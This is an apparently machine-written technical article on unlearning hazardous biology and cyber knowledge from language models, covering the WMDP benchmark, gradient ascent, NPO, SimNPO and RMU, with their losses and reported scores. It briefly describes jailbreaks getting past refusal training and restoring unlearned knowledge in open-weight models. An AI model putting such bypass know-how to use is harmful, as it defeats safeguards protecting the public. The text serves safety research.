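# Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization for removing biosecurity and cyber knowledge from language models

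## What is a hazardous-knowledge forget set, and how is forgetting measured on it?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it first grew out of privacy law, because a model trained on a person's records may still reproduce them after a company deletes the originals at that person's request. Researchers have since applied unlearning to copyrighted text and to knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

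Gradient ascent trains a language model to give unwanted text a lower probability. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same, with updates that shrink as the text becomes unlikely. A rival approach, of which representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is the best-known example, instead scrambles the model's internal activations on the text. All of these methods start from a forget set, the texts whose knowledge the researchers want to remove. Most also train on a retain set of ordinary texts in the same run to preserve the model's other abilities.

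Developers usually don't delete the dangerous documents and retrain because retraining is "prohibitively expensive", as Pan and Wang (2026) put it in *ICCU*. The cheaper standard safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge. Users can get around it with jailbreaks, prompts that make a model drop its refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that unlearning is more robust because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has. They proposed it for companies that keep a model on their own servers and can unlearn before selling access. They conceded that their method did not stop people from restoring the knowledge in a model whose weights anyone can download. Because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, they also suggested that companies keep the original model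 available to vetted users such as virologists and security professionals.

### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers commonly measure forgetting with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, along with related text corpora. It was built by a consortium of academics and technical consultants that included staff of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

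The benchmark's questions are based on threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker would proceed, and they test what the attacker would need to know. The biology topics include dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons, and research that makes pathogens more transmissible. The cyber questions follow an intrusion from reconnaissance to what the intruder does once inside, and roughly two thirds of them concern finding and weaponizing software flaws. The chemistry questions range from sourcing materials to deployment.

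The benchmark is called a proxy because a public test of truly dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components, reasoning that a model without the precursor has probably lost much of what builds on it. In their interpretation, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

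Any question that domain experts flagged as sensitive was dropped at once. Because most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, two more experts reviewed every question in those two parts. Outside lawyers then helped assess the benchmark against US export-control rules.

Li and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cyber. They used the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they were unsure whether the safety gain from unlearning chemistry would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also had some doubts about cyber, since most security knowledge serves both attack and defence. Biology includes some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the details of historical weapons programmes, that a model can probably lose without doing much harm to anyone's defences, so they thought the biology part was the most useful for reducing risk through unlearning.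 Pan and Wang do include chemistry, but they place refusal rules around the model instead of changing its weights.

The original paper by Li and colleagues exists in two versions. Some copies give 4,157 questions and call the unlearning method CUT. The version in the proceedings of ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, gives 3,668 questions and calls the method RMU. The method itself also changed. CUT steered activations in a direction computed from prompts about novices and experts, while RMU steers them in a random direction. Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable. Later papers mostly use the smaller set.

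| Part of WMDP | Questions, ICML 2024 version | Questions, copies with CUT | Source of the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1,273 | 1,520 | PubMed papers |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 2,225 | GitHub passages |
| Chemistry | 408 | 412 | none |
| Total | 3,668 | 4,157 | |

### From documents to questions

In the standard set-up, the model never trains on the test questions, because merely learning to fail 1,273 particular questions would make it no safer. Li and colleagues instead require the method to generalise from a limited sample of documents and remove a whole area of knowledge.

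The biology forget set consists of papers from PubMed, the US database of biomedical literature, including the papers that the question writers drew on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 24,453 documents. Researchers have to apply for access. To build the cyber forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub for terms from offensive security. They then had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much usable technical detail on offensive practice it contained, and kept only passages rated 9 or higher.

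Many documents in the biology forget set contain the facts behind the test questions, while passages in the cyber forget set share only the questions' topics. Cyber therefore seems to be the harder test of generalisation. For both sets, the format also changes, from running prose or code documentation in training to short four-option questions in the test.

Li and colleagues first collected matching retain sets for each subject, using general biology papers from PubMed, with the forget papers and hazardous keywords left out, and GitHub passages on topics like databases and operating systems. These sets cover the areas that unlearning is most likely to damage, but training on them, they explained, tended to teach the model again what they had just removed. Their method did better when the retain texts had little in common with the forget texts, so they switched to WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia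 articles, and released the subject-specific sets for others to try.

WikiText is still commonly paired with the WMDP corpora, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), though *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses Wikidata, a database of general facts. The original evidence for WikiText came from a method that scrambles activations, which doesn't establish whether gradient ascent and NPO also do best with it. Many papers on those methods simply take the choice from earlier work. Encyclopedia text on every subject also gives a model very little indication of where ordinary virology ends and hazardous virology begins, and Li and colleagues blamed WikiText for some of their method's imprecision.

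(A small trap in the vocabulary: *UnlearningSoup* (2026) calls MMLU its "retained set". MMLU is a test of general knowledge, so the phrase there means the abilities that ought to survive, and not WikiText or any other retain set in the sense above.)

### Scoring

The scoring software shows the model a question and four options with the letters A to D, without any solved examples beforehand, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next piece of text. Whichever letter has the highest probability counts as the answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) writes the accuracy as

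$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\}$$

where *N* is the number of questions, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's most probable option on question *i*, $y_i$ the correct one, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when they match and 0 when they do not. On WMDP this figure is the hazardous accuracy. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, and that is the usual target for a successfully unlearned model.

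The test is quick to run and easy to reproduce because the model never has to write a sentence. But a model can also pass for the wrong reasons. One that picks the letter A on every question scores about 25%, and so does one that unlearning has broken entirely. Hazardous accuracy therefore can't be interpreted without another measurement showing that the model still works.

Li and colleagues used two such measurements, MMLU and MT-Bench. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and the same software scores it in the same way. Besides the overall average, researchers look at the subjects closest to the forget sets, which are college biology and virology for biosecurity, and college computer science and computer security for cyber. MT-Bench tests the model in short conversations with follow-up instructions, and GPT-4 grades the replies. Zephyr-7B, the open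 7-billion-parameter chat model used in much of this research, scored 7.33 on MT-Bench before any unlearning, and GPT-4 itself scored 9.13. A model can keep a fair part of its MMLU score while its writing badly deteriorates, so MMLU results alone don't show whether the model can still write well.

### Chance, margins and noise

Raw accuracy is a poor basis for comparing forgetting in biology and cyber, because models start with very different scores on the two. In the versions of the WMDP paper that use CUT, Zephyr-7B scores 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cyber before unlearning. Even GPT-4 scored only 51.8% on cyber.

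A fairer unit is the above-chance margin, which is hazardous accuracy minus 25 points. The share of the margin that a method removes is then

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 25}$$

with all accuracies in percent. Suppose that some method takes exactly ten points off Zephyr-7B in each subject. On biology the margin shrinks from 40.5 points to 30.5, so the method has removed about a quarter of it. On cyber the margin shrinks from 17.9 to 7.9, and the method has removed more than half. The ten-point drops look identical in a table of raw scores.

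To score reliably well below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, a model must retain some information about which option is right and avoid that option, so such scores should not be counted as extra forgetting.

WMDP scores also have sampling error, because each part of the benchmark is a finite sample of possible questions. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *N* questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 30% accuracy, this is about 1.3 points for the 1,273 biology questions and about 1.0 point for the 1,987 cyber questions. A model that scores 27% on biology is therefore statistically indistinguishable from one that guesses, and a one-point lead for one method over another is weak evidence that it is better. Relative to the margin over chance, the cyber score is noisier even though it uses more questions. One standard error is roughly 6% of Zephyr-7B's cyber margin and 3% of its biology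 margin. These figures exclude variation between training runs and between choices of learning rate and number of steps, which can be much larger.

### What 25% stands in for

The ideal comparison for an unlearned model is an otherwise identical model that never trained on the hazardous texts. Benchmarks with invented facts can provide one, because researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on those facts and leave them out of another copy's training. For real biology and hacking knowledge, no such comparison model exists for the models in common use, because making one would require a full pretraining run on carefully cleaned data.

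The nearest thing to a reference comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models are valuable, with some reservations. The filtering covered only biology. The unfiltered model reached just 50% on the public biology questions, because the team stopped there to save computing power for the filtering experiments. The filters also deliberately erred on the side of removing too much (the stricter one discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents on keywords alone), so the filtered models were not trained on some harmless science.

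O'Brien and colleagues also built a more robust subset of the biology questions to deal with shortcuts, which are ways of picking the right multiple-choice option without knowing the fact being tested. If shortcuts work, a model that never saw a hazardous paper could still score somewhat above 25%, and an unlearned model that scores exactly 25% would have lost slightly more than the hazardous knowledge. So 25% is best treated as a convenient convention for "nothing left", accurate to within a few points.

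A bigger worry is that the public questions may not track the dangerous knowledge at all. As one check, Li and colleagues kept a private test of 122 biology questions that they had removed from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. They scored Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B on both sets of questions, before and after unlearning with their own method, and found similar accuracy on the two sets each time. The effect of unlearning from published papers therefore extended to questions they considered especially hazardous.

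That is encouraging, and the check is sensible but small. With 122 questions, the standard error is around four points, so scores described as "similar" could really differ by several points. The private questions came from the same writing process and threat models as the public ones, so agreement between them is less surprising than agreement with an independent team's test would be. The check did not cover cyber knowledge, gradient ascent or NPO.

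## How do gradient ascent, NPO and representation scrambling work on such texts?

A loss is a number that is small when a model does what its trainers want. Training changes the model's weights in many small steps to bring that number down. Most methods for unlearning the WMDP documents minimise a weighted sum of two losses,

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

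where θ stands for the weights. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the hazardous texts, and the retain loss falls as it does better on ordinary ones, usually WikiText. The constant λ sets how much the ordinary texts count. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, fixed it at 5 for their runs on the biology papers. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

### Gradient ascent

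A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text, $\pi_\theta(y)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Ordinary training raises this log-probability. Gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\in\text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

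Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reason in *Negative Preference Optimization* that because the model learned these texts by reducing its prediction error on them, increasing that error should roughly undo the learning. This is a loose approximation, because the model saw the papers during pretraining among a huge number of other documents, while the reversed steps start from its final weights.

The loss also has no lower bound. Cutting a token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), and cutting it again to one in a billion lowers the loss by another 6.9. Neither cut is likely to remove any knowledge that matters.

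The steps in gradient ascent don't get smaller either. For a token with probability *p*, the push on the token's raw score has size 1 − *p*. A token that the model gives a probability of 90% gets a push of 0.1, and one with a probability near zero gets a push close to 1 for as long as training continues. Zhang and colleagues showed with a simple classifier that pushes of constant size can move a model's output steadily away from its starting point. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar diagnosis by writing the gradient with a factor of 1/*p*, which directs training towards the tokens it has already suppressed most.

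Because the same weights handle hazardous papers and everything else, endless changes of this kind eventually damage the whole model. Zhang and colleagues observed this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on all the authors and then applied gradient ascent to a few of them. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero, and it wrote gibberish. When they removed 1% of the authors, the sixth gradient step brought the model closest to one that had never seen them, and further steps rapidly made it worse. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

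Gradient ascent also leaves open what the model should write instead. Lowering one token's probability must raise the probabilities of others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, describe a theoretical result by Ren and Sutherland, in which a single such update moves probability towards the alternatives that the model already favours. In a scientific paper, many of those would be near-synonyms of the suppressed words, so a model might lose the wording of a paper before it loses the content. (This is an inference from the theory, not a measurement.)

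### Gradient difference and LLMU

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\in\text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\in\text{retain set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Adding a retain term slows the damage without removing its cause. The forget loss has no lower bound, so it can fall far enough to outweigh any increase in the retain loss. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent with a retain term still diverged on a small synthetic classification task. When the task was to forget 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors, it peaked at the sixth step, as plain gradient ascent did, and then declined drastically.

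Some researchers replace the retain loss with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions on ordinary text have moved from the original model's. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared the two on TOFU, alongside NPO, and found that the KL penalty gave stronger protection.

LLMU, which Yao, Xu and Liu introduced in 2023, is the gradient-ascent method in the first WMDP comparison. It combines plain gradient ascent on the forget text, a "random" term that trains the model to give unrelated answers to the forget prompts, and a KL penalty on ordinary text. Li and colleagues had to adapt it to plain documents, so they dropped the question-and-answer formatting from the random term. They also cut each sample to 200 characters, about a sentence or two of a paper, and trained small add-on matrices (low-rank adaptation) instead of all the weights.

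Li and colleagues also dropped LLMU's stopping rule. The original method stops once the forget loss reaches a set limit, which guards against the runaway described above, but they ran 500, 750 or 1,000 steps regardless of the loss. They did try 36 combinations of learning rate, step count and forget weight, which partly makes up for this. Still, because they used very short excerpts and no stopping rule, their LLMU results are weak evidence of how well gradient ascent can work at its best.

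### Negative preference optimization

NPO lowers the probability of each text, as gradient ascent does, but a text's effect on the update shrinks as the text becomes less likely. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chat models on pairs of answers where people preferred one and rejected the other. DPO divides each answer's probability by its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model. It trains the model to make this ratio higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

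Zhang and colleagues treated each forget text as a rejected answer with no preferred partner and left the missing half out of the formula. Let *r* be the text's probability now divided by its probability under the original model, $r=\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. With a change of constant factor, the rest of DPO becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

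averaged over the forget set. Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and β is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. The two forms are equal because $\sigma(-\beta\log r)=1/(1+r^{\beta})$.

Training follows the gradient of this loss. The reference model never changes, so the gradient of log *r* is just the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

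NPO is therefore gradient ascent with a weight of $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$ on each text. At the start *r* is 1, so the weight is 1 and the first step is identical to gradient ascent's. As *r* falls towards zero, so does the weight. If the retain training made a forget text more likely than before, the weight would rise above 1, up to a limit of 2. The loss on each text starts at (2/β)·log 2, about 13.9 at β = 0.1, and can't fall below zero, so training can reduce it by at most that amount. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 for longer, and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

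Zhang and colleagues also proved that the distance a model moves from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Under NPO, each further unit of distance therefore takes several times as many steps as the one before. They proved this for binary logistic regression, a very simple classifier, with fewer forget examples than input dimensions and with examples that have little in common with one another. No large language model fits that description, so the theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. A logarithm also grows without limit, so a model left in NPO training would keep drifting slowly.

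The TOFU experiments are stronger evidence. NPO's forgetting levelled off after several passes through the data and stayed level. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a retain loss came statistically close to a model that had never seen them while keeping most of the unlearned model's general ability.

### What happens on a long document

Scientific papers are much longer than TOFU's answers. This difference matters a great deal for NPO because *r* compares the probabilities of entire texts, so small drops in probability on many tokens multiply.

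Suppose unlearning has lowered the log-probability of a 100-token passage by one nat per token, so that each token is, on average, about 37% as likely as before. Then log *r* = −100. At β = 0.1, $r^{\beta}$ is $e^{-10}$ and the weight is about 0.00009. At β = 0.01, $r^{\beta}$ is $e^{-1}$ and the weight is 0.54. A 10-token answer with the same drop per token still has a weight of 0.54 at β = 0.1.

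| Length of text, with 1 nat lost per token | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 100 tokens | 0.00009 | 0.54 |
| 500 tokens | effectively 0 | 0.013 |

On the 100-token passage at β = 0.1, NPO has practically stopped, but the model may well still know the facts in the passage. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.33 could easily still be the model's top choice. The passage counts as forgotten only because that exact string has become extremely unlikely.

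The NPO weight falls to one half when each token's log-probability has dropped by about 1.1/(β*L*) nats, where *L* is the number of tokens. For a 500-token passage at β = 0.1, this takes a drop of about 0.02 nats, or a 2% cut in each token's probability.

All the tokens in a passage also share a single weight. Much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific prose. If the model gets slightly worse at predicting that prose, *r* falls sharply, and the gradient on the few tokens that carry hazardous facts shrinks too.

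(A complication is that the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients by their recent size, so shrinking all of them equally would make little difference in the long run. The gradient from the retain loss doesn't shrink along with NPO's weight, though. Once the weight on the forget texts is around a ten-thousandth, nearly all of each update comes from WikiText.)

Fan and colleagues, who proposed SimNPO, reported something on TOFU that at first looks inconsistent with this example. NPO did better on the longer half of the answers than on the shorter half, with scores of 0.81 and 0.58 on a measure where 1 means indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. They argued that long answers are easier to unlearn, and they estimated the average drop per token after *t* steps as roughly

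$$\frac{\log(1+2\beta L^2 \eta t)}{\beta L}$$

where η is the learning rate. By this formula a long text starts out faster, since it contributes more tokens to the gradient, but it also levels off sooner and at a smaller drop per token. Which effect wins depends on the length, β and the number of steps. For passages of several hundred tokens and ordinary values of β, the early levelling-off seems likely to be the bigger problem.

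A smaller β is one way to deal with this. The benchmark study *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, due at a conference in February 2027) tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 on the plain-text biology papers, while the earlier SimNPO work used 0.05 to 0.2 for NPO on TOFU. However, a smaller β makes NPO behave more like gradient ascent, especially on short texts. Researchers can also cut documents into short pieces or give each token its own weight. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that per-token weighting generally beat ordinary NPO on TOFU, both at removing the targeted data and at preserving the rest. *CALIBURN* (2026) also computes its unlearning loss per token, partly to avoid length bias.

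### Does the code add up tokens or average them?

The example assumes that the training code sums the log-probabilities of a text's tokens, as the NPO formula implies. If the code averaged them instead, the text's length would not affect the weight. A text that had lost one nat per token would have a weight of 0.95 at β = 0.1 whether it had 10 tokens or 500. The weight would not fall to one half until tokens had lost 11 nats on average, a cut in probability by a factor of about 60,000. By then the model would probably be producing nonsense. With averaging, NPO at the usual values of β is therefore hardly different from gradient ascent.

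Indirect evidence suggests that common implementations of NPO sum log-probabilities over tokens rather than average them. Fan and colleagues treat NPO's log-probability as a sum in their analysis of its speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that standard DPO uses the raw sum, and that this is more common in production than the length-normalised version, but unlearning code need not follow DPO practice. Fan and colleagues found no open implementation of NPO for WMDP and adapted the TOFU code themselves, and other groups may have made other choices. A published value of β is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the code sums or averages and how long the passages were.

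### SimNPO

SimNPO drops the reference model from NPO and divides by the length of the text. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y)-\gamma\right)$$

averaged over the forget set, where |*y*| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin that Fan and colleagues normally set to zero. Their complaint about NPO was that it measures progress only against the original model. Two texts whose probability has fallen by the same factor get the same weight, even if the model had memorised one of them thoroughly and barely knew the other. They tested this by training a model on only half of TOFU's forget set and then unlearning both halves. NPO's score was 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the other, while SimNPO scored 0.70 on both. With γ at zero, SimNPO's weight is $2\bar p^{\,\beta}/(1+\bar p^{\,\beta})$ divided by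 the length, where $\bar p$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model now gives a token of the text. A long document therefore doesn't switch the push off just by being long. Because of the normalisation SimNPO needs a larger β, and Fan and colleagues searched between 1.5 and 5.5 on TOFU.

### RMU

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations or hidden state. RMU changes these numbers partway up the stack and does not use the probabilities of the texts. Li and colleagues' procedure goes as follows.

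1. Choose one layer, ℓ. After a search they settled on layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 for Yi-34B.
2. Draw a random vector with as many entries as the hidden state, each between 0 and 1, and scale it to length 1. This vector, **u**, stays the same throughout training.
3. Multiply it by a constant *c*, which sets how large the scrambled activations should be. They used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the other two models.
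4. On hazardous texts, train the activations at layer ℓ towards *c***u**.
5. On WikiText, train the activations at layer ℓ to stay where they were in a frozen copy of the original model.
6. Update only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, and within them only the MLPs, the parts of each layer that the researchers believed store knowledge.

Steps 4 and 5 correspond to the two halves of the loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

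where $M(t)$ is the hidden state at layer ℓ for token *t*, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the two texts. The constant α plays the part of λ, with values of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral. To unlearn biology and cyber together, Li and colleagues alternated, with one update on biology papers, then one on GitHub passages, and so on.

Both halves of the loss average over tokens, so document length doesn't affect them the way it affects NPO. The forget half has a minimum of zero, reached when the activations equal *c***u**, and its gradient shrinks as they approach that point. It therefore can't cause the runaway growth that gradient ascent does, though a badly chosen *c* can still do a lot of harm.

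Li and colleagues argue that RMU makes the model forget because later layers have trouble processing activations that are much larger than usual. Their later tests of CUT, the earlier version, showed that its effect came from the size of the activations, regardless of direction, which is why RMU can use a random vector. Since all the vector's entries are positive, any two draws point in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 in a large model. In Yi-34B, activations on hazardous biology texts rose sharply after around 200 training steps, while those on ordinary biology papers stayed close to their original size, even though RMU had trained the model to preserve activations only on WikiText.

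The jump in *c* from 6.5 to 300 suggests that the settings don't transfer well between models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested RMU on TOFU with Llama-2-7B and found it very sensitive to both the layer and *c*. A wrong choice of *c* could even work against unlearning. The middle layer they tried did better than the early or late ones, whereas Li and colleagues chose fairly early layers for WMDP. The difference could come from the task as easily as from the model.

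### Output probabilities or activations at one depth

Gradient ascent, GradDiff, LLMU and NPO all compute their forget loss from the model's output probabilities, so training can change weights in any layer the researchers haven't frozen. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured the effects by layer in Llama-2-7B on TOFU and found that gradient ascent's effects on both the targeted data and everything else were much larger in roughly the first third of the layers than in the middle or last third. They took this to mean that gradient ascent distorts general knowledge, which they locate in the early layers.

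RMU leaves the weights above layer ℓ unchanged. Those layers fail on hazardous text because they can't use the activations they now receive from layer ℓ, and any facts stored in their own weights are presumably still there. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

The two kinds of method also produce wrong answers in different ways. The benchmark study by Fan and colleagues compared the raw scores that versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to the letters A to D on WMDP. NPO lowered all four scores to similarly low values, far below those of the malformed text that the model now generated instead. RMU left the scores closer to the original model's but changed their order. WMDP is usually scored only by which of the four letters ranks highest, so both results count as forgetting.

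## How far do they lower hazardous accuracy, and what does that cost on general benchmarks?

Li and colleagues ran the first comparison on WMDP in 2024, and gradient ascent did badly in it. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly, 44.0% of the cyber questions and 58.1% of MMLU. After LLMU it still got 59.5% on biology and 39.5% on cyber, but its MMLU score had fallen to 44.7%. On MT-Bench, the conversation test, it went from 7.33 to 1.00, which is the lowest grade a reply can get. (These figures come from the RMU version of the paper.)

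MMLU questions also have four options, so the above-chance margin can be used for general ability too. LLMU removed 11% of Zephyr-7B's margin on biology, 24% on cyber and 40% on MMLU. The model lost proportionally more general knowledge than the hazardous knowledge LLMU targeted, which is a worse trade-off than if LLMU had reduced all three margins by the same percentage.

Li and colleagues also tried two baselines from other branches of unlearning research. SCRUB trains a model's outputs to differ from those of a frozen copy on the forget texts and to match them elsewhere. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget texts than for other data. SCRUB lowered biology accuracy to 43.8%, removing about half of the margin over chance, and left MMLU at 51.2%, but its MT-Bench score was 1.43. SSD lowered biology accuracy to 50.2% and had the worst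 MMLU of the group at 40.7%, but kept an MT-Bench score of 5.48. MMLU and MT-Bench therefore rank the three baselines quite differently. Later tests of NPO on Zephyr-7B mostly relied on MMLU alone, so they may miss damage that MT-Bench would show.

RMU, the method that the paper proposed, reached 31.2% on biology and 28.2% on cyber, with MMLU at 57.1% and MT-Bench at 7.10. It did about as well on two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Li and colleagues didn't run the baselines on those, because they had done so poorly on Zephyr-7B. (The paper's prose gives MT-Bench drops of 0.13 for Zephyr-7B and 0.54 for Yi-34B. The scores in its table imply 0.23 and 0.06, so the prose is probably left over from the CUT version.)

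LLMU's cut-down set-up makes this a weak test of gradient ascent in general, but one badly chosen learning rate doesn't alone explain the poor result. Li and colleagues plotted their whole search over settings, using the first release of the benchmark and CUT, and reported that the baselines either failed to lower WMDP accuracy or greatly reduced MMLU.

### NPO on Zephyr-7B

That comparison did not include NPO, which came out the same year. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested NPO on WMDP in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, noting that its effectiveness on hazardous knowledge had not yet been explored. In their pilot runs, plain NPO quickly wrecked the model's general ability, so they added a retain loss.

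They trained on multiple-choice questions instead of the usual papers. GPT-4o mini wrote about 10,000 questions from each of the WMDP corpora. NPO lowered the probability of the correct answer to questions drawn from hazardous papers. The retain loss raised the probability of correct answers to ordinary biology questions and of good replies in OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. After what they call a limited search, they settled on three passes through the data, with β at 0.05 and a retain weight of 0.5.

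Biology accuracy fell from 64.4% to 29.5%, and MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%. For comparison, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by the method's developers scored 29.9% on biology and 57.1% on MMLU. The two methods tie on biology, where the gap is about five questions out of 1,273. Sampling error can't explain the five-point gap on MMLU, because with some 14,000 questions the standard error of a score is only about 0.4 points.

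This was also an easier test of generalisation than the one Li and colleagues had in mind, because the training questions had the same format as WMDP's. Łucki and colleagues wrapped half of their training samples in the formatting that chat models expect, having found that a model trained without it didn't carry the effect over. With that formatting at test time the biology score was 32.1%, against 29.7% without it in the same round of testing. (The 29.5% above is for the same kind of model in the paper's main results, and a difference of 0.2 points means nothing.)

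The comparison also included a model trained with DPO to refuse the hazardous questions. It scored 27.9% on biology, lower than either unlearning method, and 49.7% on MMLU. Refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, so a biology score close to chance doesn't by itself show whether a model has lost the knowledge.

Fan and colleagues ran NPO, SimNPO and RMU on the same model in the paper that introduced SimNPO, this time with plain biology text as the forget set. They ran NPO and SimNPO for 125 steps and searched over the learning rate and β. NPO lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65% to 26% and MMLU from 59% to 44%. The paper reports one minus accuracy, so the 26% appears there as 0.74. SimNPO also lowered biology accuracy to 26%, with MMLU at 48%. RMU lowered biology accuracy less, to 32%, but kept MMLU at 57%.

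By these figures, NPO removed essentially the whole biology margin and 44% of the MMLU margin. SimNPO scored four points higher than NPO on MMLU, which was still a loss of eleven points. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining difference from RMU to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7, while the other two methods change the entire model. That's plausible, but they didn't test it. The obvious check would have been to run NPO on the same three layers.

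The same paper shows that good results on removing invented facts are a poor guide to removing hazardous knowledge. When Fan and colleagues used SimNPO to remove 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors, the model's overall usefulness score on that benchmark stayed at 0.62. On WMDP, the model lost about a third of its margin above chance on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that pushing a model away from its starting point inevitably reduces some of its ability, most evidently when the target is a capability.

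Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, from unlearning, which removes a broad concept or ability. They place TOFU close to untraining and WMDP under unlearning. Removing a few facts learned in recent fine-tuning may require only small changes to the model's weights, while removing virology knowledge absorbed from many pretraining documents may require much wider ones. If this is right, papers that tune NPO on TOFU and reuse the settings on WMDP are starting from unsuitable values.

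### Newer models

The later benchmark study by Fan and colleagues tests twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each run took 125 steps with four texts per step, so it used at most 500 texts, or about 2% of the biology forget set. They searched learning rates between 1×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵ and retain weights between 1 and 5.

In a study of quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory), Llama-3-8B-Instruct at full precision scored 28% on biology after NPO and 27% after RMU. Its MMLU accuracy was 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU. At four bits, MMLU fell to 56% for RMU and stayed at 46% for NPO. The study doesn't list the original model's accuracy beside these numbers, but if it scored between 65% and 80% on biology, both methods removed more than 90% of its margin above chance (25%). The original presumably scored at least 60% on MMLU, since RMU is unlikely to have raised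 it, so NPO lowered MMLU by at least 14 points.

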